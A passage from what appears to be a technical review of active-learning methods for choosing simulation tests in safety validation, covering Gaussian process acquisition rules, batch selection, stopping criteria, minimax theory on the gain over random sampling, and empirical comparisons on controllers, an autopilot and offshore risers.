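This rule fixes the problem with edges. In the hand example, s is 0.99 at 7 degrees and 0.79 at 6 degrees. But if all angles from 1 to 7 count equally, a run at 6 degrees removes about 25% more variance overall than a run at 7 degrees, because half of the angles that a run at 7 degrees would inform lie outside the range. The rule is still designed to make margins accurate, so it can use runs where the system clearly passes.

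Stepwise uncertainty reduction aims directly at the failure probability. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability*, derive it from a Bayesian treatment of the problem. For each candidate, the tester works out how uncertain the failure probability would be after a run there, and picks the candidate that leaves the least uncertainty on average. One way to measure what remains is

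∫ q(x′)(1 − q(x′)) w(x′) dx′

where q is the predicted chance of failure after the run. An input contributes most when it has even odds of failing and occurs often in operation. *Estimating a probability of failure with the convex order in computer experiments* (2019) uses the same principle to add runs when the credible interval for the failure probability, the range that the surrogate considers plausible, is too wide.

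Mutual information replaces that measure with entropy. A candidate's score is the current total entropy minus the expected total entropy after the run, which is the information the run should provide about the boundary. *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources* (2018) calculates the entropy at each input from the probabilities that the margin lies below, inside or above a narrow band around zero. The band can shrink as the surrogate's uncertainty falls, so that the search locates the boundary roughly at first and then more precisely.

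These rules take more computation because the tester doesn't know the result of a run in advance. To score one candidate, they have to consider a range of possible margins, update the surrogate for each and measure the remaining uncertainty across the whole input space. With 10,000 candidates, ten possible results for each and 10,000 inputs at which to measure the uncertainty, choosing one test takes a billion predictions, compared with 10,000 for U. Integrated variance reduction avoids averaging over results, because the variance doesn't depend on them, but it still compares every candidate with every other input.

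Quindlen and colleagues consider refitting the surrogate for every candidate intractable, so they count only the improvement at the candidate itself. Several of the simple rules are shortcuts of this kind. Choosing the input with the largest standard deviation amounts to variance reduction that ignores every other input, and choosing by pass/fail entropy amounts to mutual information with the same omission. The full calculation is easier to justify for slow systems, because an hour spent choosing a test adds little when the run takes a day.

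### Weighting by the operating distribution

The single-input scores also don't account for how often each input occurs. Moustapha and colleagues describe a criterion by Sun and colleagues that does, by multiplying the chance of a wrong prediction, Φ(−U), by the input's probability density in operation.

Suppose the four candidates are approaches to the runway, with glide angles of 4 degrees for A, 3.5 for B, 6 for C and 4.5 for D. Under the bell curve for glide angle, their densities relative to the density at 3 degrees are 0.14, 0.61, 0.000000015 and 0.011. The weighted scores are then 0.021 for A, 0.096 for B, practically zero for C and 0.0045 for D. Weighting therefore moves the next run from D to B, because although D's prediction is two and a half times as likely to be wrong, approaches like B are 55 times as common. Weighting would also change the choice under the largest-standard-deviation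 rule from C to B.

Straddle scores don't work well when weighted by input density because they can be negative. Multiplying a negative score by a tiny density brings it closer to zero, so a rare input can move up the ranking just because it is rare.

Weighting suits a tester estimating a failure probability, but not one mapping the safe region. It also makes the choice of tests depend on the operating distribution, which is a guess. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, suspects that weighting can crowd the tests into one part of a failure region and leave the rest untested.

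### The three rules of Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues address this by gradually reducing the weight in Bayesian safety validation, the method they applied to the runway detector. In each round, the method makes three choices using the same surrogate, which here predicts the chance of failure, q, from pass/fail results.

Uncertainty exploration maximises

s(x) · w(x)^(1/(αt))

where t is the number of the round and α sets how fast the weight fades. As t grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the weight approaches 1 for every input. Applied to the four candidates with α = 1, the rule would prefer B to C up to round 43. From round 44 it would choose C, whose larger standard deviation finally outweighs its rarity. Likely inputs get tests early on, and the rest of the space gets them later if the budget lasts.

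Boundary refinement maximises

[q(x)(1 − q(x)) + 0.1 s(x)] · w(x)^(1/(αt))

The product q(1 − q) is largest, at 0.25, on the predicted failure boundary, where the surrogate gives even odds of failure. The term 0.1s favours the less certain stretches of that boundary and, when there is no boundary to refine, directs tests to uncertain regions. Because the weight fades, the rule selects tests first on the stretches where aircraft often fly, then on the others.

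Failure region sampling treats an input as a possible failure if q + 0.1s is at least 0.5. It draws one of these inputs at random, with probability proportional to (q + 0.1s) · w(x). If no input qualifies, it draws from the whole space in proportion to q + 0.1s. The rule is based on importance sampling, where the best distribution contains only failing inputs, in proportion to how often they occur. Drawing from that distribution requires knowing where the system fails, so the method uses the surrogate's current estimate instead.

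The tester then runs the detector on all three inputs, refits the surrogate and starts the next round. Moss and colleagues ran 333 rounds, or 999 tests. Different rules can pick the same input. Before the first test, the surrogate gives every approach the same s and a 50% chance of failure, so exploration and boundary refinement would both pick the most likely approach, at 3 degrees and 0.1 miles from the runway.

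Each rule makes up for a weakness in another. Exploration can find a new failure region but doesn't trace its edges, which boundary refinement does. Boundary refinement can get stuck on the first region it finds, and when used alone on the problem with two square failure regions, it gave an estimate that was off by 94%. Failure region sampling supplies likely failures for engineers to study but gives little information about where the failures stop.

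The combination's estimate of the failure probability was off by 3.6%, hardly better than the 4.4% for exploration alone. Its main advantage on that problem was in finding failures. About 30% of its runs found one, compared with 4% for exploration, and it found a more likely failure than any single rule or pair of rules did. A tester who only wanted the failure probability could reasonably have used exploration alone.

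After the last round, Moss and colleagues evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 inputs. The estimated failure probability is the share of the operating weight on inputs where q is at least 0.5. This wouldn't work for a system with random results, where the same input can both pass and fail. For such systems, they draw the exploration and boundary inputs at random too, with high-scoring inputs more likely to be drawn. They weight each real result by the input's operating density divided by its probability of being drawn. The surrogate still guides the sampling, but the estimate is the weighted share of real runs that failed.

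### Choosing several tests at once

Many testers can run several simulations in parallel, and choosing tests in batches also means refitting the model less often. Quindlen and colleagues added 300 runs to an initial 50 in batches of five, which takes 60 refits instead of 300. But a tester can't just take the five tests with the best scores, because they will often be so close together that the first result would make the other four almost redundant.

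Quindlen and colleagues spread out the inputs in each batch with a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random sets that favours dissimilar members. They turn the entropy scores into a probability distribution and draw about 1,000 candidate inputs from it, without running them. They then compute a table of similarities among the candidates and use it to draw a batch. The probability of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of that set's part of the table.

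For two inputs with correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ². With the kernel from the hand example, two approaches 0.1 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.995 and a determinant of 0.01. Two approaches 2 degrees apart have a determinant of 0.98, so the process is about 99 times as likely to select that pair as the first. High-scoring regions still get most of the runs because most of the 1,000 candidates come from them.

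In another approach, the Kriging believer, the tester chooses tests one at a time but delays running them. The tester picks the best-scoring input, pretends it returned exactly the predicted margin, and updates the surrogate. This leaves every predicted margin unchanged but reduces s around the chosen input, so the next pick usually lies elsewhere. When the batch is full, the tester runs it and replaces the pretended margins with real ones. If the prediction for the first input is badly wrong, the tester has chosen the rest of the batch on false information, which is a reason to keep batches small while the surrogate is still poor.

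Yeh tested the believer alongside two other ways of choosing a batch from a pool of candidates. One penalises candidates similar to those already in the batch. The other clusters all candidates with a U below 2 and takes tests from different clusters. The believer met the stopping rule in fewer runs than the best method that searched the whole input space instead of a pool, in all four cases where that comparison was informative.

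### Searching for the best-scoring input

AK-MCS chooses tests from a fixed pool, the same random sample it uses to estimate the failure probability, so each tested input counts towards the estimate. The pool contains few steep approaches, so the choice of tests is already partly weighted towards more likely inputs.

This stops working when failures are very rare. If the system fails once in ten million inputs, a pool of a million has a 90% chance of containing no failing input. Moustapha and colleagues suggest generating the pool with a better estimation method and renewing it in each round. One such method, subset simulation, approaches failure in stages. It finds the quarter of inputs with the lowest predicted margins, generates many more inputs like them, takes the lowest quarter of those, and continues until the margins reach zero. At 100,000 predictions per stage, it needs about 12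 stages to reach a failure probability of one in ten million. Random sampling would need about a billion predictions to estimate that probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

Quindlen and colleagues choose tests from a fine grid, which has 40,401 points for a system with two inputs and 937,692 for an autopilot with four. Lämmle and colleagues draw up to 50,000 new candidates evenly across the input space in each round, because they care about every part of it equally.

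A continuous search uses an optimiser to look for the best score anywhere, not just within a pool. Bect and colleagues called the restriction to a sample "obviously sub-optimal", and in principle a continuous search can find a score at least as good as the best in the pool. With plain U, however, every point on the predicted boundary has the best possible score, zero, including points so far out that the system will never encounter them. Yeh therefore maximises a score weighted by the operating density and penalises correlated inputs when choosing a batch.

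A test with a higher score isn't necessarily more useful, because the score comes from a surrogate that may be wrong. Yeh mentions Cole and colleagues' observation that some randomness in the search helps avoid bad choices. Yeh's own comparison showed no general advantage for continuous search, and Yeh recommends the pool as the default.

### Deciding when to stop

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of runs, as Moss et al. and Quindlen et al. did. Other rules are meant to end testing when more runs would make little difference.

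Some stopping rules use the acquisition score. AK-MCS stops when every candidate has a U above 2, so that no prediction has more than a 2.28% chance of being wrong. Moustapha and colleagues call this extremely conservative, because a handful of candidates very close to the boundary can keep the testing going. Some testers stop even if a small share of candidates has a lower U. Bichon and colleagues stop when the largest expected feasibility falls below 0.001, but how strict that threshold is depends on the units. Recording a margin in miles instead of feet would divide every score by 5,280 and could end the testing too early.

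Lämmle and colleagues stop testing when the average chance of a wrong prediction across the candidates is low enough. This average can mislead when failures are rare. If the pool has a million inputs and the surrogate predicts 1,000 failures, an average chance of 0.1% means 1,000 expected wrong predictions, as many as the predicted failures. Yeh's rule avoids this problem by dividing the expected number of wrong predictions by the number of predicted failures. Testing stops when this ratio is at most 2% in two consecutive rounds, which here allows at most 20 expected wrong predictions.

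Another option is to stop testing when upper and lower bounds on the failure probability are close together. Moustapha and colleagues calculate the probability twice, with every predicted margin raised by two standard deviations and then lowered by two. They convert each probability to a reliability index, which is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve's upper tail has that probability. Testing stops when the two indices differ by no more than 1% of the main estimate's index, three times in a row. At a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the index is 3.09, and the 1% limit allows a difference of about 10% in the probability.

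Moustapha and colleagues also tried stopping when the index changes by no more than 0.5% between rounds, again three times in a row. This usually ends testing sooner, and it works with surrogates that provide no standard deviation. But the estimate can also stay constant because the recent runs were all in the same place. Requiring both this rule and the bounds gives some protection, although both rely on the same surrogate and can be met when the estimate is wrong if the surrogate has missed a failure region.

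## What theory says about the possible gain

Choosing tests saves the most when a system has one input and a single threshold. Suppose the input runs from 0 to 1, the system passes below an unknown threshold and fails above it, and repeated runs always agree. The tester first runs the system at 0.5. If the system passes, the threshold is in the upper half, and if it fails, the threshold is in the lower half. The next test goes in the middle of that half. Each test halves the interval that could contain the threshold, so after 20 tests the interval is 1/2²⁰ wide, or about one millionth.

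Twenty tests placed uniformly at random do much worse than bisection. They divide the range into 21 gaps with an average width of 0.048, but the threshold is more likely to lie in a wide gap than a narrow one. The gap that contains it has an average width of about 2/21, or 0.095. Twenty evenly spaced tests would leave a gap of 0.048, and an even grid would need about a million tests to match bisection.

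Part of this gain comes from knowing that there is only one threshold. Suppose all inputs are equally likely in operation and half of them fail. The usual estimate from 20 random tests, the fraction that fail, is then off by 0.088 on average. A tester who knows there is a single threshold can instead place it midway between the closest passing and failing inputs in the same results, which reduces the average error to 0.024. By also using this knowledge to choose the tests, through bisection, the tester can bring the error below 0.0000005.

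*Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, by Castro and Nowak, also describes a version of bisection for random results. The tester keeps a probability distribution for the threshold, tests at its median, and then shifts probability towards the side that the result favours. If 10% of results are wrong, a failure at 0.5 raises the probability that the threshold lies below 0.5 from 50% to 90%. For a variant that restricts the tests to a grid, the expected error after n tests is at most √2 exp(−nc²/2), where c is the smallest difference between the chance of failure and 50%. With 10% of results wrong, c is 0.4, so about 180 tests guarantee an expected error below one in a million.

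The gain is smaller if the chance of failure rises gradually through 50%, because results close to the threshold are almost coin flips. Castro and Nowak measure the excess error, which is how much more often the tester wrongly predicts a run's result than someone who knows the true chance of failure for every input. If the chance of failure rises linearly, the excess error falls at best as 1/n with active learning and as 1/n^(2/3) with passive learning, where the tester chooses all the inputs in advance.

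### More inputs

With two inputs the threshold becomes a curve, and with ten it becomes a nine-dimensional surface. A tester can trace this boundary by bisecting along many parallel lines. If the boundary crosses each line once and isn't too steep, locating it to within about 0.01 with two inputs takes about 100 lines with 7 tests on each, or 700 tests, compared with 10,000 for a grid. With three inputs, bisection takes about 70,000 tests and a grid takes 1,000,000.

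Line searches need one-fourteenth as many tests as a grid in both cases, but each extra input multiplies the number of tests by 100 for both methods. If the number of tests is fixed, the advantage of line searches therefore shrinks as inputs are added. With 10,000 tests and two inputs, a grid locates the boundary to about 0.01 and line searches to about 0.001. With ten inputs, the figures are 0.40 and 0.37.

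Castro and Nowak prove similar results for smooth boundaries in general. They compare the best possible methods by their worst-case excess error over a whole class of systems, which statisticians call a minimax comparison. The fastest possible rates are:

Active: n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 2))

Passive: n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 1))

Here ρ = (d − 1)/α, where d is the number of inputs and α is the smoothness of the boundary. A boundary with limited slope has α = 1, and one with limited curvature as well has α = 2. The noise exponent κ is 1 if the chance of failure jumps past 50% at the boundary, which includes systems with no randomness, and 2 if it rises through 50% in a straight line. For α = 2, the exponents of 1/n are:

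| Inputs | Chance of failure at the boundary | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Jumps (κ = 1) | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Rises gradually (κ = 2) | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10 | Jumps (κ = 1) | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 10 | Rises gradually (κ = 2) | 0.31 | 0.27 |

With κ = 2 and two inputs, ten times as many tests divide the error by 6.3 with active learning and by 3.7 with passive learning. With ten inputs, they divide it by 2.0 and 1.8. (The error falls faster in the last row than in the row above because a wrong call near the boundary costs little if the system passes and fails there about equally often.)

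The formulas also give the number of tests needed to reach a chosen excess error e. Passive learning needs (1/e)^(1/κ) times as many tests as active learning, whatever the number of inputs. For an excess error of 1% with κ = 2, it needs ten times as many. Leaving out constant factors, a system with two inputs needs about 300 tests with active learning or 3,000 with passive learning, and a system with ten inputs needs about 3 million or 30 million. At three minutes a run, 3 million tests take about 17 years.

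Castro and Nowak also construct a method that achieves the active rate up to a logarithmic factor, by searching along lines and joining the results with polynomials, but the conditions are strict. The boundary must be a single surface that crosses each line once, which rules out a detector that misses the runway on both steep and shallow approaches. The tester has to know α and κ, which Castro and Nowak don't expect in practice. The density of inputs must also stay above a positive minimum. The detector's bell curve for glide angle meets this condition, but its density at 7 degrees is about a hundred-trillionth of its peak, so the constant factors could be enormous.

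In other theorems, whether active learning always has the better rate depends on the assumptions. Hanneke and Yang (2015), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, prove that under a standard noise condition it eventually needs fewer tests whenever the boundary comes from a family of limited complexity, such as all straight lines. *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning* (2021) allows more flexible boundaries and whole regions where the system passes and fails equally often. It shows that no active method can then improve on passive learning if the inputs are spread nearly evenly. A deterministic simulator has no such regions, so this result matters mainly for systems with random results.

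### When nothing links the inputs

All of these gains depend on one result giving information about other inputs. Suppose instead that exactly one of N cells fails, each is equally likely to be the one, and a pass in one cell gives no information about which of the others fails. The tester stops after finding the failure.

Until then every result is a pass, so even a tester who reacts to results has only one possible sequence of tests to follow. The failing cell is equally likely to be first, second or last in that sequence. The average number of tests is therefore

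(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2

for every order that doesn't repeat a cell. Drawing cells at random with repeats takes N tests on average, so avoiding repeats at most halves the work, and no surrogate can do better.

The grid of 2,440 approaches to the runway would take 1,220.5 tests on average, or about two and a half days. If the cells were in a line and all those beyond some point failed, bisection would find that point in 12 tests. A bisecting test has even odds, so its result has an entropy of 1 bit, whereas the result of the first test of the unlinked cells has an entropy of about 0.005 bits.

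A Gaussian process with a very short length scale describes the case where test results are unlinked, because each run then gives the surrogate almost no information about other inputs. A longer length scale speeds up the search only if the real system is as smooth as that length scale implies.

Pass/fail results also limit the possible gain, even when the cells are linked. Until the runway detector first misses, every result is "detected", so a tester with a fixed selection rule could list all the tests up to that point in advance. The surrogate can still spread those tests sensibly, but the results don't affect which tests are chosen. Safety margins can guide the choice even before the first miss, because passing by 0.1 and passing by 2 suggest different places to look next.

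### Tests that the tester could choose in advance

Some rules don't use the test results, even when the system returns margins. With fixed kernel settings, a Gaussian process's standard deviation doesn't depend on the margins, so the largest-standard-deviation rule amounts to a space-filling design, and the tester could run all the tests in parallel. Integrated variance reduction doesn't depend on the margins either, even when the tester weights it by the operating distribution to put more tests where inputs are common.

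Refitting the kernel settings lets test results influence the choice of later tests again. If margins change quickly with glide angle and slowly with time of day, maximum likelihood shortens the length scale for angle. The largest-standard-deviation rule then selects more angles and fewer times of day. But each length scale applies across the whole input space, so refitting changes the spacing along each input but still spreads the tests evenly instead of concentrating them around the failure boundary.

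A rule that uses the predicted mean can concentrate tests near the boundary between passing and failing. In the earlier hand example, the tester ran the detector at 3 and 5 degrees. If the margins are +1 and −1, U is smallest at 4 degrees, so the next test goes there, between the pass and the failure. If both margins are +1, U is 1.8 at 4 degrees but only 0.12 at 1 and 7 degrees, so the next test goes to one end of the range. Under the largest-standard-deviation rule, the next test goes to an end in both cases.

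Whether a tester loses anything by ignoring earlier results when choosing tests depends on what the tester wants to know. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) sets out a classical theorem on this from information-based complexity, the mathematical study of what any method can achieve with a limited number of measurements. The theorem applies when the tester wants an accurate estimate of the margin everywhere and knows only that the margin belongs to some class of functions, such as those with limited slope. The class must be symmetric (reversing the sign of any member gives another member) and convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member). Under these conditions, using earlier results to choose later tests can at best halve the worst-case error.

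In the proof, *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) runs the adaptive method on a system whose margin is zero everywhere and uses the inputs it tests as the fixed design. Among the functions in the class that are zero at those inputs, let g be one that reaches the largest value, r. The adaptive method can't tell g from −g, because both return only zeros at the inputs it tests, so its error on one of them is at least r.

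For the fixed design, suppose two functions f₁ and f₂ both fit the results. Then (f₁ − f₂)/2 is also in the class and is zero at every tested input, so its size never exceeds r. The two functions therefore differ by at most 2r. Because the true function also fits the results, any function that fits them has an error of at most 2r. Krieg and Ullrich add that the factor of 2 often disappears, including when the error is measured by its largest value over all inputs.

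Random tests are a fairly good fixed design for this purpose. For functions of one input with limited slope, Krieg and Ullrich show that uniform random tests match the best fixed design up to a constant factor if the tester measures average error. If the tester measures the largest error, random testing takes more tests by a logarithmic factor, because chance leaves some gaps unfilled. For example, if the input range is divided into 100 equal intervals, hitting every interval takes about 519 random tests on average, but missing a few hardly affects the average error.

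### When reacting to results helps

The theorem applies only to linear targets, where the answer for the sum of two functions is the sum of their answers. The average margin is linear, but the failure boundary and the failure probability are not. Krieg and Ullrich give an example of a nonlinear target, the point where an increasing function crosses zero. The best fixed design of n tests has a worst-case error of 1/(2(n + 1)), while bisection has an error of at most 1/2^(n+1).

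A nonlinear target doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. Falsification often means searching for the lowest margin, which is also nonlinear. For convex and symmetric classes of functions, Krieg and Ullrich report that the best adaptive search for a minimum has a worst-case error at least half that of the best fixed design for recovering the whole function. A system with comfortable margins everywhere except in one narrow dip is hard for any method, for much the same reason as the unlinked cells. Halving the error can still save many tests, because with ten inputs and limited slope, a fixed design needs about 1,000 times as many runs to do so.

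Adaptive testing can help much more when the tester knows something that breaks the symmetry. Suppose the tester knows that the margin never rises as the glide angle increases. Reversing the margin's sign would give one that never falls, so the class isn't symmetric. Krieg and Ullrich give a similar example with functions that only increase but may do so sharply, by up to the square root of the change in input. With n tests, the error of a fixed design falls as 1/√n. An adaptive method can use bisection to find the input where the function reaches each of a series of levels, and its error falls as (log n)/n. Ignoring constants, the error after 10,000 tests is about 0.01 for the fixed design and 0.001 for the adaptive method.

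*On the power of adaption and randomization* (2024) gives an example that resembles a tree of cells. Each cell has a non-negative value, the values add up to at most 1, and no cell has a larger value than its parent. Every cell above a large value must therefore be at least as large, so an adaptive tester can find large values by following them down from the top. With n tests, adaptive testing achieves an error of at most 1/(n + 3), while the error of any fixed design falls no faster than 1/(√n log n).

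*On the power of adaption and randomization 2* (Krieg, Novak and Ullrich, October 2026) limits such gains for linear targets and convex classes. It shows that the best fixed method with 2n − 1 measurements has at most 27n times the worst-case error of the best adaptive or randomised method with n. For n = 20, that limit is 540 times. Bisection with 20 tests exceeds it, with an error about 26,000 times smaller than that of 39 evenly spaced tests, because finding a threshold isn't a linear problem. The limit also assumes that the fixed method can measure any weighted combination of margins, but a tester can only run one input at a time.

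### Guarantees for Gaussian process rules

None of these results shows that a Gaussian process rule will find the failure boundary. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Krause and colleagues, 2013) proves a guarantee for a close relative of the straddle rule. The method labels a finite list of inputs. In each round, it calculates the interval μ ± √β·s for each unlabelled input and intersects it with that input's earlier intervals. It labels an input safe if the resulting interval lies above zero, or failing if it lies below, with a tolerance of ε. It then tests the unlabelled input whose interval extends furthest to both sides of zero.

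With probability at least 1 − δ, every label is right except possibly where the true margin is within ε of zero. For a squared-exponential kernel and d input variables, testing ends after at most T tests, where T is the first number for which T/(log T)^(d+2) is at least C/ε², and C depends on the kernel settings, the list of inputs and δ. The guarantee requires the margin to be a random draw from the Gaussian process that the tester uses, with the right kernel settings and normally distributed noise of known size.

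The theorem also requires a much wider margin than the straddle rule's 1.96 standard deviations. For 2,440 approaches and δ = 5%, the margin √β is 4.8 standard deviations at the first test and 6.4 at the hundredth. The theorem's limit on the number of tests is very loose. With two inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, it would be about 6 million even if C were only 1. A similar proof works for the largest-standard-deviation rule, whose tests could all be chosen in advance, so the theorem doesn't show that reacting to results saves any tests.

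Stepwise uncertainty reduction has a different kind of guarantee. In *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments*, Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger (2016) prove that the version based on q(1 − q), where q is the predicted chance of failure, is consistent, meaning that the share of the operating distribution that the surrogate misclassifies goes to zero with probability 1 as the number of tests grows without limit.

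Bect and colleagues start from the fact that another run can't increase the remaining uncertainty on average. Because the uncertainty can't fall below zero, the expected improvements from the chosen runs must shrink to zero. They then show that if no possible run is expected to reduce it, no uncertainty is left. The proof needs a closed and bounded input space, continuous margins and known noise levels. The margin must again be a draw from the tester's own Gaussian process.

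A rule that reduces only the variance of the failure probability has a weaker guarantee. Bect and colleagues give an example in which the margin is a straight line through zero with a random slope, for inputs from −1 to 1. Half the inputs fail whatever the slope, so the failure probability is known before any test. The rule therefore rates all inputs equally and could test zero forever, which would never show which half fails.

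Bect and colleagues acknowledge that almost any space-filling sequence is also consistent if it eventually comes arbitrarily close to every input. Their theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show that active learning is better than such a sequence. It does show that the rules it covers, which look only one step ahead, won't get stuck except on a set of functions that has probability zero under the Gaussian process. Yarotsky found one such function, on which expected improvement, a popular rule for optimisation, never locates the best value. An engineered system isn't a random draw from a Gaussian process, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a rule won't get stuck on it.

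*Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (Bemporad, 2026) avoids that assumption by searching for the input where the surrogate's true error is largest, adding it to the data and refitting. If the system and the surrogate both have limited slopes, a long enough search bounds the surrogate's error everywhere. However, every step of the search evaluates the real system, and the proof relies on the search eventually coming close to every input. If the slopes add up to 10 and the tolerance is 0.1, "close" means within 0.01. Covering the space that finely with a grid takes about 5,000 runs for two inputs between 0 and 1, and about 10²² for ten. The method therefore suits functions that are quick to evaluate, such as a controller's formula, better than slow simulations.

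## Controlled comparisons with random sampling

These theorems don't show how many runs a Gaussian process rule saves on a particular system, so researchers have measured the savings. They use either an invented problem with a known answer or a simulator fast enough to run on every input of interest. They give each method of choosing tests the same number of runs and compare the errors.

In most of these studies, researchers build the random baseline by drawing inputs uniformly from the input space and fitting the same surrogate to the results as they do for guided tests. They don't use the k/n estimate from a sample of the operating distribution. Their baseline is the right one for judging the choice of tests because nothing else differs. It is also harder to beat than k/n, since a fitted model can make good use of random results, as in the earlier example with a single threshold.

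### Maps of the safe region

Quindlen and colleagues compared rules for mapping the safe region of several control systems. Their main example is an adaptive controller, which estimates two unknown properties of a machine while steering it. These two properties are the inputs, and a fine grid represents the input space. The controller passes if it keeps the machine within 1 unit of a reference path for 40 seconds.

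For simulations without noise, Quindlen and colleagues chose runs by pass/fail entropy and counted the grid points that the surrogate misclassified. Each repetition had 350 runs, 50 of them random. For noisy simulations, they used the rule that reduces the variance of the pass probability and measured the average error in that probability. Those repetitions had 450 runs, again with 50 random. In both studies, every rule started from the same random runs and used the same kind of surrogate.

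The table shows how far their rule's mean error finished below that of each alternative.

| System | Inputs | Repetitions | Largest standard deviation | Mean closest to zero | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller, no noise | 2 | 100 | 24% | 35% | at least 24% |
| Adaptive controller with timed targets, no noise | 3 | 100 | 35% | 33% | lower in at least 95% of repetitions |
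| Autopilot, no noise | 4 | 100 | 37% | up to 50% | up to 50% |
| Adaptive controller, noise | 2 | 100 | 31% | 29% | 35% |
| Drone task allocation, noise | 2 | 250 | 10–20% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Autopilot, noise | 4 | 120 | 27% | slightly lower | 27% |

The number of runs saved by a 35% lower error depends on how quickly the error from random sampling falls as runs are added. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, random sampling would need about 1,065 runs to match the guided rule's 450. If it is inversely proportional to the number of runs, random sampling would need about 690. Either saving is useful, but much smaller than the gain from bisecting a single threshold.

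A tester usually verifies a system only once, and that one run can turn out worse than the average. On the noise-free adaptive controller, the entropy rule finished with a higher error than the largest-standard-deviation rule in 12 of the 100 repetitions. On the noise-free autopilot, the entropy rule had the lowest error in every repetition.

The autopilot turns a simulated de Havilland Beaver, a small propeller aircraft, to a new heading. The aircraft must stay within 35 feet of its starting altitude, or within 55 feet in the noisy version, which adds turbulence. Each setting specifies the initial roll, pitch and heading and the aircraft's inertia. After 500 noise-free runs, 100 of them at randomly chosen settings, the surrogate misclassified fewer than 3% of the settings on average.

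In light turbulence, testing where the predicted margin was closest to zero worked almost as well as the rule Quindlen and colleagues designed. They explain that because the turbulence was light, the chance of passing changed only where the average margin was near zero. In heavier turbulence, the simpler rule did much worse, so it is risky to use when the tester doesn't know the noise level in advance.

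The gain was smallest for the four drones, which divide the work of watching fires and pass if they reach a minimum score. The inputs are wind speed and direction, and random delays can make the drones miss a task's time window.

All of this relied on refitting the kernel settings as results came in. When Quindlen and colleagues kept the initial settings throughout their tests of the noise-free adaptive controller, extra runs could make the predictions worse.

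Quindlen and colleagues also tested systems that return only a pass or a failure. For these they used a support vector machine and chose runs near its predicted boundary, so the experiment does not test Gaussian process uncertainty. One system was the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard equation whose solutions either settle down or diverge, depending on two starting values. Over 50 repetitions of 250 runs, guided tests gave a lower and less variable error than random ones, on average. Both did better than a mathematical certificate that wrongly rejected nearly 12% of the starting values.

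For the oscillator, Quindlen and colleagues also estimated the surrogate's error by cross-validation, and the estimate rose as they added guided runs. Guided runs cluster around the boundary, where predictions are hardest, so cross-validating on them overstates the surrogate's error. An accurate estimate required a separate set of random runs. A comparison that counts only the runs used for fitting omits these extra runs, which a tester with random data can avoid.

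### Smaller gains with more inputs

Lämmle and colleagues found a much smaller gain over random sampling. They look for the inputs on which a model is valid, meaning its error stays within a tolerance. They first tried eight invented error surfaces with two to eight inputs, repeating each test 30 times with a budget of 60 runs per input. Their score, F1, combines precision (the share of accepted inputs that are valid) with recall (the share of valid inputs that the surrogate accepts). Their selection rule's average F1 over the course of testing was 76.5%, compared with 74.55% for random selection.

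The choice of surrogate mattered far more than the method of picking tests. When Lämmle and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with boosted decision trees, a guided rule averaged only 39%, much worse than random sampling with the Gaussian process.

They then validated four kinds of trained machine learning models, which had learned to imitate two standard test functions called Michalewicz and Rosenbrock. Combining the final average precision and recall into an F1 score gives these results:

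| Function | Inputs | Runs | Guided tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michalewicz | 2 | 120 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Michalewicz | 4 | 240 | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Michalewicz | 8 | 480 | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Rosenbrock | 2 | 120 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Rosenbrock | 4 | 240 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Rosenbrock | 8 | 480 | 93.3% | 94.4% |

The advantage is smaller with four inputs than with two, and is gone with eight. The minimax rates for smooth boundaries predict this pattern, although six rows are weak evidence for a trend.

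Lämmle and colleagues put more weight on precision, because accepting an invalid input is the more dangerous mistake. Guided tests had higher precision in every row. On the eight-input Rosenbrock function, 5.5% of the inputs the surrogate accepted after guided tests were invalid, compared with 7.8% after random tests. But after guided tests the surrogate also rejected 7.9% of the valid inputs, compared with 3.2% after random tests. A tester with random data could make the same trade by accepting only inputs with a higher predicted chance of being valid, so the gain in precision is not clear evidence that the guided tests were better.

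### Load cases for an undersea pipe

Active learning made a bigger saving on a problem with 33 numerical inputs, which at first seems to contradict Lämmle and colleagues. The problem concerns offshore risers, pipes that carry oil from the seabed to a floating platform. Designers must check each riser against many sea conditions. Elsas, Casaprima and Menezes (2020), in *Accelerating engineering design by automatic selection of simulation cases*, had already simulated all 526 combinations of current and wave for six riser designs, so they could treat the results as unknown and measure how quickly a surrogate recovered them.

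The active learning procedure started from 25 random cases and then repeatedly ran the case whose predictions had the largest standard deviation, averaged across six outputs. The procedure was repeated with 33 different random starts. For one output, a load factor that must not exceed 1, the typical prediction error was around 0.025 after about 100 runs. Random sampling needed more than 250 runs to reach a similar error.

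The problem is easier than it looks, because most of the 33 numbers describe one current at different depths. Elsas and colleagues say that many cases differ only slightly. Random selection therefore wastes runs on near-duplicates, which a rule that selects unfamiliar cases avoids.

The error measure also favours the guided rule because it covers only the cases not yet run. The guided rule runs the strangest cases first, which leaves an easier set to predict. For an engineer who has to check these 526 cases, the saving is still real, because every case already run has an exact answer. The result is weaker evidence that a surrogate trained this way would do better on new sea conditions.

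### Estimates of the failure probability

The largest reported gains are in estimating the failure probability. Moss and colleagues tested Bayesian safety validation on three invented problems with two inputs each. In the ellipse problem, the system fails inside part of an ellipse far from the likely inputs. In the two-squares problem, it fails inside two separate squares. The three-region problem has three rounded failure regions and an operating distribution with several peaks.

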